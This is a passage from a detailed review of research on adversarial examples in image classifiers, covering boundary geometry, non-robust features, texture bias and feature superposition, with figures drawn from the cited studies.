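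Smaller networks that separated pairs of CIFAR-10 classes were less resistant to random changes. When these changes were ten times as long as the crafted ones, at least one of the 2,000 fooled the networks on about 41% of the vulnerable pictures. If the boundaries were flat, we would expect about 0.02%. The boundaries probably curve, or other parts of them lie nearby, so the flat model explains the direction of the effect much better than its size.

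Sutton and colleagues add that the contrast between random noise and attacks depends on a gap between the pictures and the classifier's boundary. In a model where the typical gap shrinks to zero as the dimension grows, random noise causes errors at a steady rate. A small gap is enough to make a classifier look stable under noise while leaving it open to attack.

### Changes that leave the data behind

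Tanay and Griffin's account of tilted boundaries already assumed that real pictures fill only a thin part of pixel space. If that part is a curved surface (a manifold), most directions lead away from it. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) emphasise the number of these directions, called the codimension, because a high codimension gives an attacker many ways to move an input away from the data.

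In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) describe how training might produce such a boundary. If we picture all photographs as lying on a horizontal sheet in a room, the boundary between pandas and gibbons is, on their account, an extreme case of a tilted boundary. It lies almost flat against the sheet, passing just below the pandas and just above the gibbons, rather than crossing the sheet upright like a wall between the two groups.

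They divide training into two phases. First, the network corrects its mistakes by moving the boundary towards the misclassified pictures, which lie on the sheet, so the boundary soon runs close to the sheet whether it started above or below. Then the boundary forms shallow dimples that put each picture on the correct side. The dimples can stay shallow because the scores change steeply above and below the sheet, but this steepness also means that a tiny vertical step changes the label. Such a step leads away from real gibbons as well as real pandas, which would explain why the change looks like noise rather than a gibbon.

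The researchers could watch both phases happen in two and three dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 network, they measured the average distance from test pictures to the boundary, which fell quickly during the first few passes through the training data and then levelled off. They also approximated the sheet for real pictures with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds it, and compared unrestricted attacks with attacks that could move only along the sheet.

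Attacks along the sheet needed much larger changes, while attacks that could only leave it needed almost exactly the same change as unrestricted ones. But this is weaker evidence than it appears. If a network is nearly linear around a picture, restricting an attack to any random flat subspace with k of the n dimensions makes the required change about √(n/k) times as long. The measured increases are close to this:

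| Pictures | Inputs (n) | Dimensions of the sheet (k) | Measured increase along the sheet | Increase for a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 3.6 times | 7.0 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 6.2 times | 4.9 times |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 5.7 times | 6.5 times |

Only the CIFAR-10 network was harder to fool along the sheet than expected for a random subspace. The results fit the dimpled model, but they also fit a boundary that has no particular relation to the sheet.

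The appearance of the changes is more distinctive, because changes along the sheet often made visual sense. One attack opened the loops of an 8 to make a 2, and another painted the grass around a plane blue, as if to turn the plane into a ship at sea. Even so, adversarial examples do not always have to leave the data, because every error that Gilmer and colleagues found on their spheres was a valid data point. Shamir and colleagues also do not explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, though they suggest that different networks may share weaknesses because they learn from the same sheet.

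### How far networks fall short of the best classifier

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) also derives the √n gap between random and crafted changes for linear classifiers. The gap alone does not indicate a badly trained network, because even an ideal classifier can have one, as Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*. They therefore compare the smallest change that fools a network with the smallest change that fools the best possible classifier.

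In their basic example there are n classes, each consisting of one point with n random coordinates. The points are at least about √(2n) apart, so a classifier that chooses the nearest point withstands any change up to half that distance, which is about 274 for n = 150,528. The network in the theorem is mostly linear and outputs 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class, so it can score a class only by the part of its point that is at right angles to all the other points. That part is roughly 1 long, while the whole point is about √n long. An attacker can change the label by altering only that part, and the size of the alteration needed does not grow with n. The network is therefore about √n times less robust than the best classifier, because it uses only a small part of the available information. The researchers call this feature compression.

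Of the geometric explanations, this one comes closest to the claim that networks lack context, because the network doesn't use some of the evidence in its input. But this evidence consists of components of a random list of numbers, and the theorem includes no distinction between an object and its surroundings.

The evidence from real pictures is limited. Using ImageNet, Gao and colleagues paired each of four photographs of English springers with the closest photograph of an Afghan hound. Fooling a network took a change of 6% to 8% of half the distance between the two photographs. But pixel similarity is a poor way to recognise a dog's breed, so half that distance is a poor guide to how robust the best possible classifier could be. A fairer test used five handwritten 7s, which the researchers turned into 1s by erasing part of the upper stroke. The attacks needed changes of 25% to 82% of half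 the distance between each 7 and its 1, a much smaller shortfall than would be expected from √n for digits with 784 inputs.

### Measuring the boundary around real pictures

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how far the decision boundary lies from ordinary pictures and how sharply it bends. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures, they searched for the shortest change that altered the label, then for the shortest such change at right angles to it, and so on until they had 50 directions. They also measured distances along random mixtures of these directions.

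The boundary stayed close throughout. An L2 change of 0.5 along any one of the first ten directions was enough to fool an ordinarily trained network on every picture. The distance grew slowly and smoothly as the researchers added directions, further evidence against isolated pockets of wrong answers. Fifty directions are under 2% of the 3,072 available, and the method searches for the closest ones first, so the results do not describe the boundary in every direction.

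The study compares networks of the same design with and without adversarial training. The adversarially trained network was less accurate on clean pictures, at 90.8% against 95.3%, but its decision boundary was much farther from them. Under a change of 0.5 in the most damaging direction, it kept an accuracy of 65.4%, while the other network fell to zero. This differs from the two spheres, where robustness could improve substantially only if ordinary errors became rarer. For CIFAR-10, the way a network is trained matters a great deal, and the ordinary network was well short of any limit set by geometry. The study cannot test the inevitability theorems directly, because it does not measure the best robustness that any classifier could achieve.

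Adversarial training also made the boundary flatter. This is hard to reconcile with the dimpled model, in which adversarial training deepens the dimples and makes the boundary bend more sharply. But Paiton and colleagues measured curvature only at selected points, so sharper bends may exist elsewhere.

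## Predictive patterns that people do not use

Near-linear arithmetic and high-dimensional geometry describe how close a classifier's errors can lie to ordinary pictures, but they don't explain why training produces such a fragile boundary when a safer one may exist. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the fragility comes from the data. On their account, photographs contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that predict the label, even in pictures the network has never seen. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so a network learns to use these patterns as readily as a tail or a pair of ears. An attacker can then fool the network by reversing the faint pattern without changing the tail or ears.

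If this is right, the altered panda image contains real evidence for "gibbon" that people cannot see. The network would then be fragile because it uses more of the image than people do, which is nearly the opposite of lacking context.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Take two labels and write y = +1 for "gibbon" and y = −1 for "panda". Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, for instance a measure of how furry the picture looks. They shift and scale each feature so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

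average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst change in the allowed set Δ:

average of [ min over δ in Δ of y × f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but its worst-case average is below zero, so the attacker can turn it from evidence for the right label into evidence against it.

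If a feature is a weighted sum f(x) = w·x whose average agreement with the label is ρ, the lowest average an attacker with an L2 budget of ε can produce is ρ − ε‖w‖. If the pictures vary along the direction of w with a standard deviation of σ, scaling the feature to a variance of 1 makes ‖w‖ equal to 1/σ, so the attacker can lower the average by ε/σ. Since ρ can never exceed 1, any such feature is non-robust if σ is smaller than ε. With a budget of 0.5, the usual one for CIFAR-10, and a σ of 0.1, the attacker can lower the average by 5.

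Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries also rely on directions in which the pictures hardly vary. In their account, the tilt adds little or nothing to accuracy, whereas Ilyas and colleagues hold that some of these directions help predict the label.

The definition alone cannot separate these two possibilities. In the earlier example of a tilted boundary, the score x₁ + 100x₂ counts as a useful, non-robust feature, although x₂ predicts nothing. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) objected that one can build such a mixture from any robust feature, so every dataset has non-robust features under this definition. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such mixtures, but argue that their experiments rule them out as the explanation, because a network could not learn anything correct from changes to x₂.

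### Training on rebuilt pictures

In their first experiment, the researchers tried to remove the non-robust features from the training data. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and treated the values in its last layer before the logits as the features it uses. For each training picture, they picked another at random and altered it by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same values in that layer. They then put the altered picture in a new training set with the first picture's label. Whatever remained of the randomly chosen picture could not predict that label, because the researchers had chosen the picture without looking at the label.

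They then trained a new network on the rebuilt pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test pictures. As a control, they repeated the procedure using the features of an ordinarily trained network.

| Training method and pictures | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at L2 0.25 | Accuracy at L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
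| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt from the adversarially trained network's features | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt from an ordinary network's features | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Changing only the pictures raised accuracy at the smaller budget from 4.5% to 48.2%. The control shows that rebuilding pictures does not by itself make a network robust. Networks of other designs gave the same results, so the rebuilt pictures did not simply encode the settings of the original network.

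It is less certain how much robustness a classifier gains from training on the rebuilt pictures. Ilyas and colleagues ran attacks of up to 2,500 steps, which lowered accuracy by no more than two points. But *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found only limited robustness against AutoAttack, a more reliable attack, with an L-infinity budget. Some of the gain is probably real, since the control shows none, but training on these pictures is no substitute for adversarial training.

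### Training on labels that look wrong

The second experiment keeps the faint patterns but makes the visible content misleading. The researchers used an ordinarily trained classifier to run a targeted attack on every training picture, with an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. They then labelled each altered picture with the attack's target class. For example, the attack might imperceptibly change a picture of a cat until the classifier answered "deer". The picture would then enter the new training set labelled as a deer, although a person would still see a cat.

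They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels. When they chose the target labels at random, the network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad groups of animals, the figure was 87.9%. The CIFAR-10 result is easier to interpret, because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in those groups are kinds of dog.

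A stricter version used a fixed rule that moved each class to the next one on the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every deer "dog". Visible shapes predicted these shifted labels perfectly in training, so a network that relied on them would call every cat in the test set a deer. But the new network classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly and gave the shifted label for only 16.2%.

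When Ilyas and colleagues instead used an adversarially trained network to craft the changes, the result reversed. The new network was correct on 5.8% of the test pictures and gave the shifted label for 65.5%. The attack on the robust network had left few faint patterns strong enough to learn from, so the new network learned from the shapes.

Accidental patterns in one training set would not help a network classify new pictures, so the experiment is evidence against overfitting as the whole explanation. On CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, the networks also scored 44% with the fixed rule and 55% with random labels.

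The experiment may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. The researchers used a ResNet-50 to craft relabelled pictures, then trained networks of five designs on them. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that learned more from these pictures. Networks that learn the same faint patterns from the data would share weaknesses.

### What the replies changed

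The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test these claims. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that two initially sceptical commenters independently reproduced the relabelling result. Later disagreement was mainly about what the result means.

One of the two, Goh (2019), asked in *Robust Feature Leakage* whether the new networks might be learning from faint traces of robust features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Labelling the pictures at random removes the feature's link with the label, but an attack aimed at "cat" can raise the feature slightly, and a network could learn from that increase. Goh trained a linear classifier that could use only ten robust features. It scored 23.5% after training on the randomly labelled pictures and 6.8%, below chance, after training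 on those labelled by the fixed rule. Part of the 63.3% scored with random labels therefore comes from robust features, but this objection does not seem to apply to the 43.7% scored with the fixed rule.

Nakkiran, the other sceptic, built adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. The method changes a picture to push one network towards a target label while pushing ten others, of the same design but trained separately, towards the true label. Under an L-infinity budget of 8/255, these changes fooled the first network on 98.6% of pictures, but they made a newly trained network give the target label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these examples, a network trained on them gave the correct label for 2.5% of test pictures and the shifted label for 75.9%.

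These changes exploit quirks of one network, so not all adversarial examples come from predictive patterns. They also strengthen the link between predictive patterns and transfer, since changes that did not transfer contained nothing another network could learn. Nakkiran's results with the standard attack weaken a different part of the original claim. Under the L-infinity budget, the new network was correct on 23.7% of test pictures but gave the shifted label for 40.4%. Networks can learn from the faint patterns, but whether they rely more on those patterns than on visible shapes depends on the attack.

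Nakkiran also gave an example of fragility without any faint pattern in the data. Each picture is entirely black or entirely white except for slight pixel noise, and 10% of the pictures have the wrong label. A linear classifier can withstand a change of 0.9 to every pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. A ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of them. A change of 0.01 then altered its answer on almost every test picture. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, but further training made it fragile by bending its boundary around the mislabelled pictures.

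Something similar may happen with real data. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and Kanade, 2020) reports wrong labels in MNIST and CIFAR and identifies them as one cause of adversarial examples. Removing them was not enough to make networks robust.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) raised a different objection, based on experiments without perturbations. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two passes, reaching 63.1% test accuracy, and ran it on the 50,000 training pictures. Wallace then trained a second network only on the 18,768 pictures that the first had misclassified, using the first network's wrong answers as labels. The second network classified 49.7% of the test pictures correctly. Wallace concluded that the labels carry information about the network that produced them, so a new network trained on them partly copies the old one. In another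 test, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothes, and a new network trained only on those pictures and labels classified 91% of handwritten digits correctly.

In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had meant the copying of features. A half-trained network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". A second network that learns this association will often be right about frogs. They added that copying cannot be the full explanation, because a new network learns nothing correct from Nakkiran's pictures, even though those pictures also carry the original network's labels. This reply seems sound, though *Distill*'s commenters had considered only some of the alternatives. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another, in which the network represents features in overlapping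 directions.

Engstrom and colleagues also narrowed their claim. They argue that fixing the quirks of networks would not eliminate adversarial examples, and none of the replies refutes this. They do not claim that every adversarial example comes from a predictive pattern, or that the dataset alone causes them.

### How real the patterns are

A pattern can predict labels even if it carries little information about the object. If someone adds a small mark to every training picture of a frog, a network will learn to predict "frog" from the mark. Li and colleagues suspected that non-robust features resemble such planted marks, and tested whether these features help networks trained without labels.

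The researchers used three training methods that do not need labels: matching two altered versions of the same picture, filling in missing patches, and removing noise. They trained networks by each method on pictures containing only robust or only non-robust features, then fitted a linear classifier to what the networks had learned. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across these methods and ordinary labelled training was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples made to fool networks trained by one method rarely fooled networks trained by another.

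The comparison may favour labelled training, because Li and colleagues extracted all the features from networks trained on labels. But they extracted the robust features in the same way, and those remained useful. The faint patterns therefore seem to be shortcuts that suit one kind of training. This makes them unlikely to represent knowledge about cats or deer, even though the relabelling result showed that they predict the labels of unaltered pictures.

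People may fail to use these patterns because they cannot see them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, suggests that human vision may not be sharp enough, or that people may be unable to take in fine detail spread over a whole picture. When ImageNet photographs were reduced to their finest detail, they looked plain grey to people, but a network still chose the right label out of 1,000 for half of them.

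Some of what a perturbation contains is meaningful to people, however. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) attacked 200 ImageNet pictures from 20 classes. For each picture, they averaged 2,700 perturbations from 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the picture per network. Averaging cancelled much of the noise, and the outline of the original object appeared. People who saw only the averaged perturbation picked the correct class 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% expected from guessing.

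In these untargeted attacks, the averaged changes looked like a negative of the object already in the picture. Adding the negative to a picture of a shark reduces the contrast of the parts that identify the shark, so it partly erases the shark instead of drawing another animal. At 0.02 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, the averaged changes reduced the average accuracy of four networks from 81.8% to 13.2%, whereas changes from a single network reduced it to 63.3%.

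Menn and colleagues then split the averaged perturbations into the part on the object and the part around it. The object part alone lowered accuracy to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. The background part alone lowered it only to between 60.6% and 69.0%, although it covered a larger area. For these attacks, most of the harm came from changes to the object. This is some evidence against the explanation that the classifier fails because it lacks information about the scene.

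Averaging over 270 networks selects what the networks have in common, so the outlines do not show that every perturbation depicts an object. When perturbations were made from a single network, a network not used in the attack recognised the original object in them only about 5% of the time, no better than chance. The outlines do suggest that networks use some of the same features as people, and that attacks which transfer well act partly on those features.

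### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Networks also differ from people in how they use patterns that anyone can see. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this on convolutional neural networks (CNNs) in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They made pictures whose shape and texture conflict by using style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another. In one example, they gave a photograph of a cat the texture of elephant skin. A ResNet-50 labelled the original photograph "tabby cat" with 71.1% confidence and the repainted version "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence.

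The researchers made 1,280 such pictures from 16 categories and showed them briefly to ten people, who had to choose the category they saw. They gave the same pictures to four networks trained on ImageNet. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks mostly chose the texture:

| Network | Texture | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 57.1% | 42.9% |
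| GoogLeNet | 68.8% | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 82.8% | 17.2% |

The original objects were on white backgrounds, so a misleading scene does not explain the difference. People told to choose the texture still strongly preferred shape.

Training on ImageNet does little to make a network prefer shape over texture. A modified ResNet-50 that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 × 9 pixels, far too small to show the shape of most objects, included the correct label in its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for the unmodified network. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose shape over texture 81% of the time, up from 22%, which suggests that the texture bias comes largely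 from the data rather than the network's design.

Relying on texture fits the idea that networks use whatever predicts the label, but a texture is not what Ilyas and colleagues call a non-robust feature. Replacing a cat's fur with elephant skin is a large, obvious change, and a network could rely on texture and still withstand every change too small to see.

A preference for shape also does not guarantee robustness. The network trained only on repainted pictures did better than the ordinary one with most kinds of noise and with altered contrast, but worse with blur. On a benchmark of 15 common kinds of image damage, its error score was 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 76.7. Training on both repainted and ordinary pictures reduced the score to 69.3. Geirhos and colleagues did not test adversarial perturbations.

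All four networks in the main comparison are convolutional designs from 2012 to 2015, so their percentages can't be assumed to hold for current models. In 2026, researchers were still working on ways to give convolutional networks a shape bias (*Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*).

In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether human-like features bring robustness to small changes. They measured the smallest L2 change that fooled each of 283 networks, and compared the location of the changes with maps of the parts that people consider important, such as an animal's face. More accurate networks generally needed larger changes (rank correlation 0.70), but those changes matched the human maps less well (correlation −0.53). So the higher tolerance did not come from using the same features as people.

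Linsley and colleagues improved both measures by adding a term to training that rewards a network for relying on the parts that people mark. Fooling a ResNet-50 trained this way took an average change of 14.7, compared with 24.0 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but the network trained with the new term was 14% more accurate. Successful attacks on networks trained with this term tended to distort the parts that people use, such as a monkey's face. The attack took only three steps, so a longer search might find smaller changes. The important parts of an object include its texture as well as its shape, so this is evidence for human-like features in general rather than shape in particular.

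### What adversarial training does to learned features

The definitions of useful and robust features imply that adversarial training should discourage a network from using non-robust features. Ordinary training rewards a network for giving weight to a feature in proportion to the feature's average agreement with the label. Adversarial training instead uses the average agreement under worst-case changes to the input. That average is negative for a non-robust feature, so giving the feature weight raises the loss, however well it predicts the labels of unaltered pictures.

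Ilyas and colleagues worked this out for two classes whose pictures form bell-shaped clouds with the same spread around two different averages. The best ordinary classifier weights each direction by the gap between the class averages divided by the variance, so directions with little variance get very large weights. Adversarial training leaves the averages as they are but replaces each variance s with

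s/2 + c + √(cs + s²/4),

where c is a positive number that depends on the budget and shrinks to zero with it. Suppose that the gap is the same in two directions, with variances of 1 and 0.01. Ordinary training gives the second direction 100 times the weight of the first. If c is 0.1, the variances become about 1.19 and 0.137, and the ratio of the weights falls to about 9. The classifier still uses the low-variance direction, but much less. Its weights also line up better, in the worst case, with the line between the two class averages, which is the direction that Tanay and Griffin used as their reference for an untilted boundary.

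The proof covers a slightly simplified version of the problem and small budgets, but its prediction agrees with the features of real networks. Pictures rebuilt from an adversarially trained network's features show visible edges and sensible combinations of colours. Li and colleagues note that pictures rebuilt from an ordinary network's features look like noise.

Giving up predictive patterns lowers accuracy on clean pictures. It also leaves less information in each training picture, so a network probably needs more pictures to learn the task. The lost patterns may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) attributes part of it to features that adversarial training has trouble learning, and improves both clean and robust accuracy by changing the labels used in training. Accuracy and robustness also need not conflict.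 Ilyas and colleagues constructed a small dataset for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, and adversarial training finds it although ordinary training does not.

The features that remain are robust only to the changes used in training. In one comparison mentioned in the *Distill* discussion, adversarial training lowered a network's accuracy on pictures with simulated fog from 85.7% to 55.3%. Adversarial training mainly protects against changes in fine detail, but fog changes a picture smoothly over large areas.

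Adversarial training also doesn't teach a network which part of the picture is the object. Linsley and colleagues found that fooling adversarially trained networks took large changes, which matched the human maps moderately well, but successful attacks still altered the surroundings at least as much as the object.

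## Features that share the same directions inside a network

Robust and non-robust features are patterns in pictures, and their definitions don't specify how a network stores what it has learned. How it stores this information could itself make the network fragile. Each layer outputs a fixed number of values, but a network may need to track far more properties of a picture than that. It can do so through superposition, which means storing more features than a layer has dimensions, so that their directions overlap. An attacker might then change one feature by making small changes to many others that overlap with it.

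### Packing features into too few dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature as a property of the input, such as the presence of a floppy ear, that a layer represents as a direction. If the property is present with strength a, the layer's output moves a distance a in that direction. A later layer can recover the strength by taking a weighted sum of the output, using the direction as the weights. A layer with 20 values can hold at most 20 directions at right angles to one another, so any further feature has to overlap with some of them.

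If w₁, w₂ and so on are directions of length 1, and a₁, a₂ and so on are the strengths, the reading for feature i is

aᵢ + the sum, over every other feature j, of aⱼ × (wᵢ·wⱼ).

The second part is interference, the contribution of other features to the reading. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features whose directions lie in a plane, 120° apart. Each pair has an overlap of −½. If only the first feature is present, with a strength of 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, so the result is exactly right. But if all three are present with equal strength, their directions cancel, and the layer's output is the same as if none were present.

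Packing more features into a network than it has dimensions works best when the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues showed this with small networks that compress a list of feature values x into a shorter list h = Wx and then rebuild it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The columns of W are the feature directions, and b is a list of constants called biases. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features when features were usually present, four when each was absent 80% of the time, and all five when each was absent 90% of the time. Without the ReLU, a network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

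The ReLU alone does not remove positive interference, but adding a negative bias does, because it lowers every reading before the ReLU acts. Suppose a present feature reads 1 and an absent one reads 0.2 because of interference. A bias of −0.2 changes these readings to 0.8 and 0. The network then slightly underestimates the present feature, but the interference disappears on ordinary inputs.

### What overlap gives an attacker

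Suppose a layer stores 100 features as vectors of length 1, spread evenly over 20 dimensions. If W is the matrix with these vectors as its columns, then WWᵀ is 100/20, or 5, times the identity matrix, so the squared overlaps of any one feature with all 100, itself included, add up to 5. Its overlap with itself is 1, so the other 99 squared overlaps add up to 4, and a typical overlap is about 0.2 in size.

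Suppose an attacker changes the 100 feature values by a nudge of L2 length δ. Before the bias and the ReLU, the reading of a feature is a sum of the feature values weighted by these overlaps. The weight vector has length √5, so the worst nudge moves the reading by √5 δ, or about 2.24δ. If the features did not overlap, a nudge of the same length could move the reading by at most δ.

The worst nudge changes the feature by only 0.45δ and each of the others by about 0.09δ, up or down according to the sign of its overlap, but the others together account for 80% of the movement. On ordinary inputs, few features are present and their overlaps have mixed signs, so the bias can usually offset the interference. An attacker gives all the contributions the same sign, and their sum can exceed the bias.

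This is the same arithmetic as in the linear account, applied to features instead of pixels. It also suggests why training might produce a boundary like Tanay and Griffin's tilted one, since extra weights on rarely present features do little harm on ordinary data. Unlike overfitting, the problem would not disappear with more data. Elhage and colleagues point out that for sparse features the best network may use superposition even with unlimited data.

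"Toy Models of Superposition" tested whether small networks become easier to fool when they store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The test changed inputs by up to 10% of the average input's length. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and the vulnerability closely followed the number of features stored per dimension. The researchers were hesitant to say how far this explains adversarial examples in practice.

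### Raising and lowering superposition in toy models

Three years later, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis made the stronger claim that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, varying how often each feature was present from always to 10% of the time. Sparser features led to more superposition, and the networks became easier to attack. Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs, but they argue that this should make the sparse networks look more robust, because fewer ReLUs are active for an attack to act through.

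They then adversarially trained networks at the same levels of sparsity. These networks were more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined in detail, the one without adversarial training had about twice as much interference between features on average.

But the amount of superposition did not fully determine vulnerability. Networks became temporarily more robust when their features formed opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are easier to exploit than others.

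They also left open why adversarial training reduces superposition. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that the network discards non-robust features and so has fewer to store. Elimadi used the same toy network but made 30 features strong by multiplying their values by 6, and 70 weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2. With adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested. With ordinary training, it dropped no features at two of those levels.

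The experiment's design made this result almost certain, so it is only weak evidence for joining the two accounts. The attack budget was 10% of the average input's length, or roughly 1, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attacker could therefore change any weak feature by about five times its maximum value, so the network had little reason to keep it. The toy task was also to rebuild the input, so these features were not predictive patterns in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues.

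### Looking for superposition in image networks

Researchers know all the features in a toy network because they put them there. In an image network they have to estimate the features, usually with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's output as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long learned list. If the layer packs many features into overlapping directions, its output should be harder to rebuild this way.

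Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on four ResNet18 networks for ImageNet, one trained normally and three trained against L2 attacks of increasing size. With the same number of directions allowed per input (8, 16 or 32), the autoencoders reconstructed the outputs of the more robust networks more accurately. This fits the idea that robust networks have less superposition. But adversarial training also removes much of a network's response to fine detail, which might make its outputs simpler to describe whether or not the remaining features overlap. Shi and colleagues also note that Gorton and Lewis did not test other explanations for the lower error.

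In a second test, Gorton and Lewis counted the autoencoder's active features. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 for clean pictures to 351 under a many-step attack. We would expect this rise if the attack works by nudging many features at once. But a one-step attack raised the count only to 128, and an autoencoder might need extra features to describe any unusual output.

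Gorton and Lewis admit that nobody has a way to change superposition directly in a real network and see whether its robustness changes. Their image experiments only change robustness and measure the effect on superposition, so they cannot show how much of a real network's fragility comes from overlap between features.

Even that direction is in dispute. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured the effect of adversarial training with a different statistic. They took each autoencoder feature's share pᵢ of the total activity and computed the number of "effective features" as

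F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

A hundred equally active features count as 100, while two features with 90% and 10% of the activity count as about 1.4. Dividing this effective number of features, F, by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition, which correlated at 0.94 with reference values in toy models.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can increase or reduce superposition, depending on how hard the task is for the size of the network. If superposition causes vulnerability, the training should reduce it everywhere. In small networks that separated only two classes of MNIST digits or clothing pictures, the number of effective features rose to as much as twice its starting value. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. The deep-layer rise vanished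 when the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width.

These results show that robust networks do not always store fewer features. They are weaker evidence against the idea that overlap creates weak points, because F measures how many features a layer uses, not how their directions are arranged. A network with spare capacity could add features and still arrange them less harmfully. The two studies of ResNet-18 may not conflict, since sorting ImageNet into 1,000 classes is much harder for a network of that size than sorting CIFAR-10 into ten. Bereska and colleagues warn that their counts depend on the quality of the autoencoder and are suitable only for comparisons.

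### Interference between classes

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026; first posted in October 2025) examines the last layer, where the features are known, so it doesn't need autoencoders. It treats the weights that produce each class's logit as that class's direction. A ResNet-18 for ImageNet computes 1,000 logits from 512 values, so these directions cannot all be at right angles to one another.

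Their first task is artificial. The input is a list of numbers divided into blocks, one per class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. The network has to pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. Because the correct class can be found by addition, the researchers could check without human judgement that an attack had changed the network's answer but not the correct one.

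To raise the logit of class t over that of class s as much as possible within an L2 budget, the attacker should use

δ ∝ Eᵀ(wₜ − wₛ),

where E is the matrix that compresses the input and wₜ and wₛ are the two class directions. In the trained networks, this means changing the inputs of every class in proportion to the overlap between its direction and wₜ − wₛ. An attack that turns class 2 into class 6 therefore also alters the evidence for classes 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7.

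Attacks found by following the gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this formula, where 1 means the same direction and random changes score about 0. This agreement is weak evidence about superposition, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two logits, whether or not the classes overlap. Removing the overlap gave better evidence. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the network learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When the researchers forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs.

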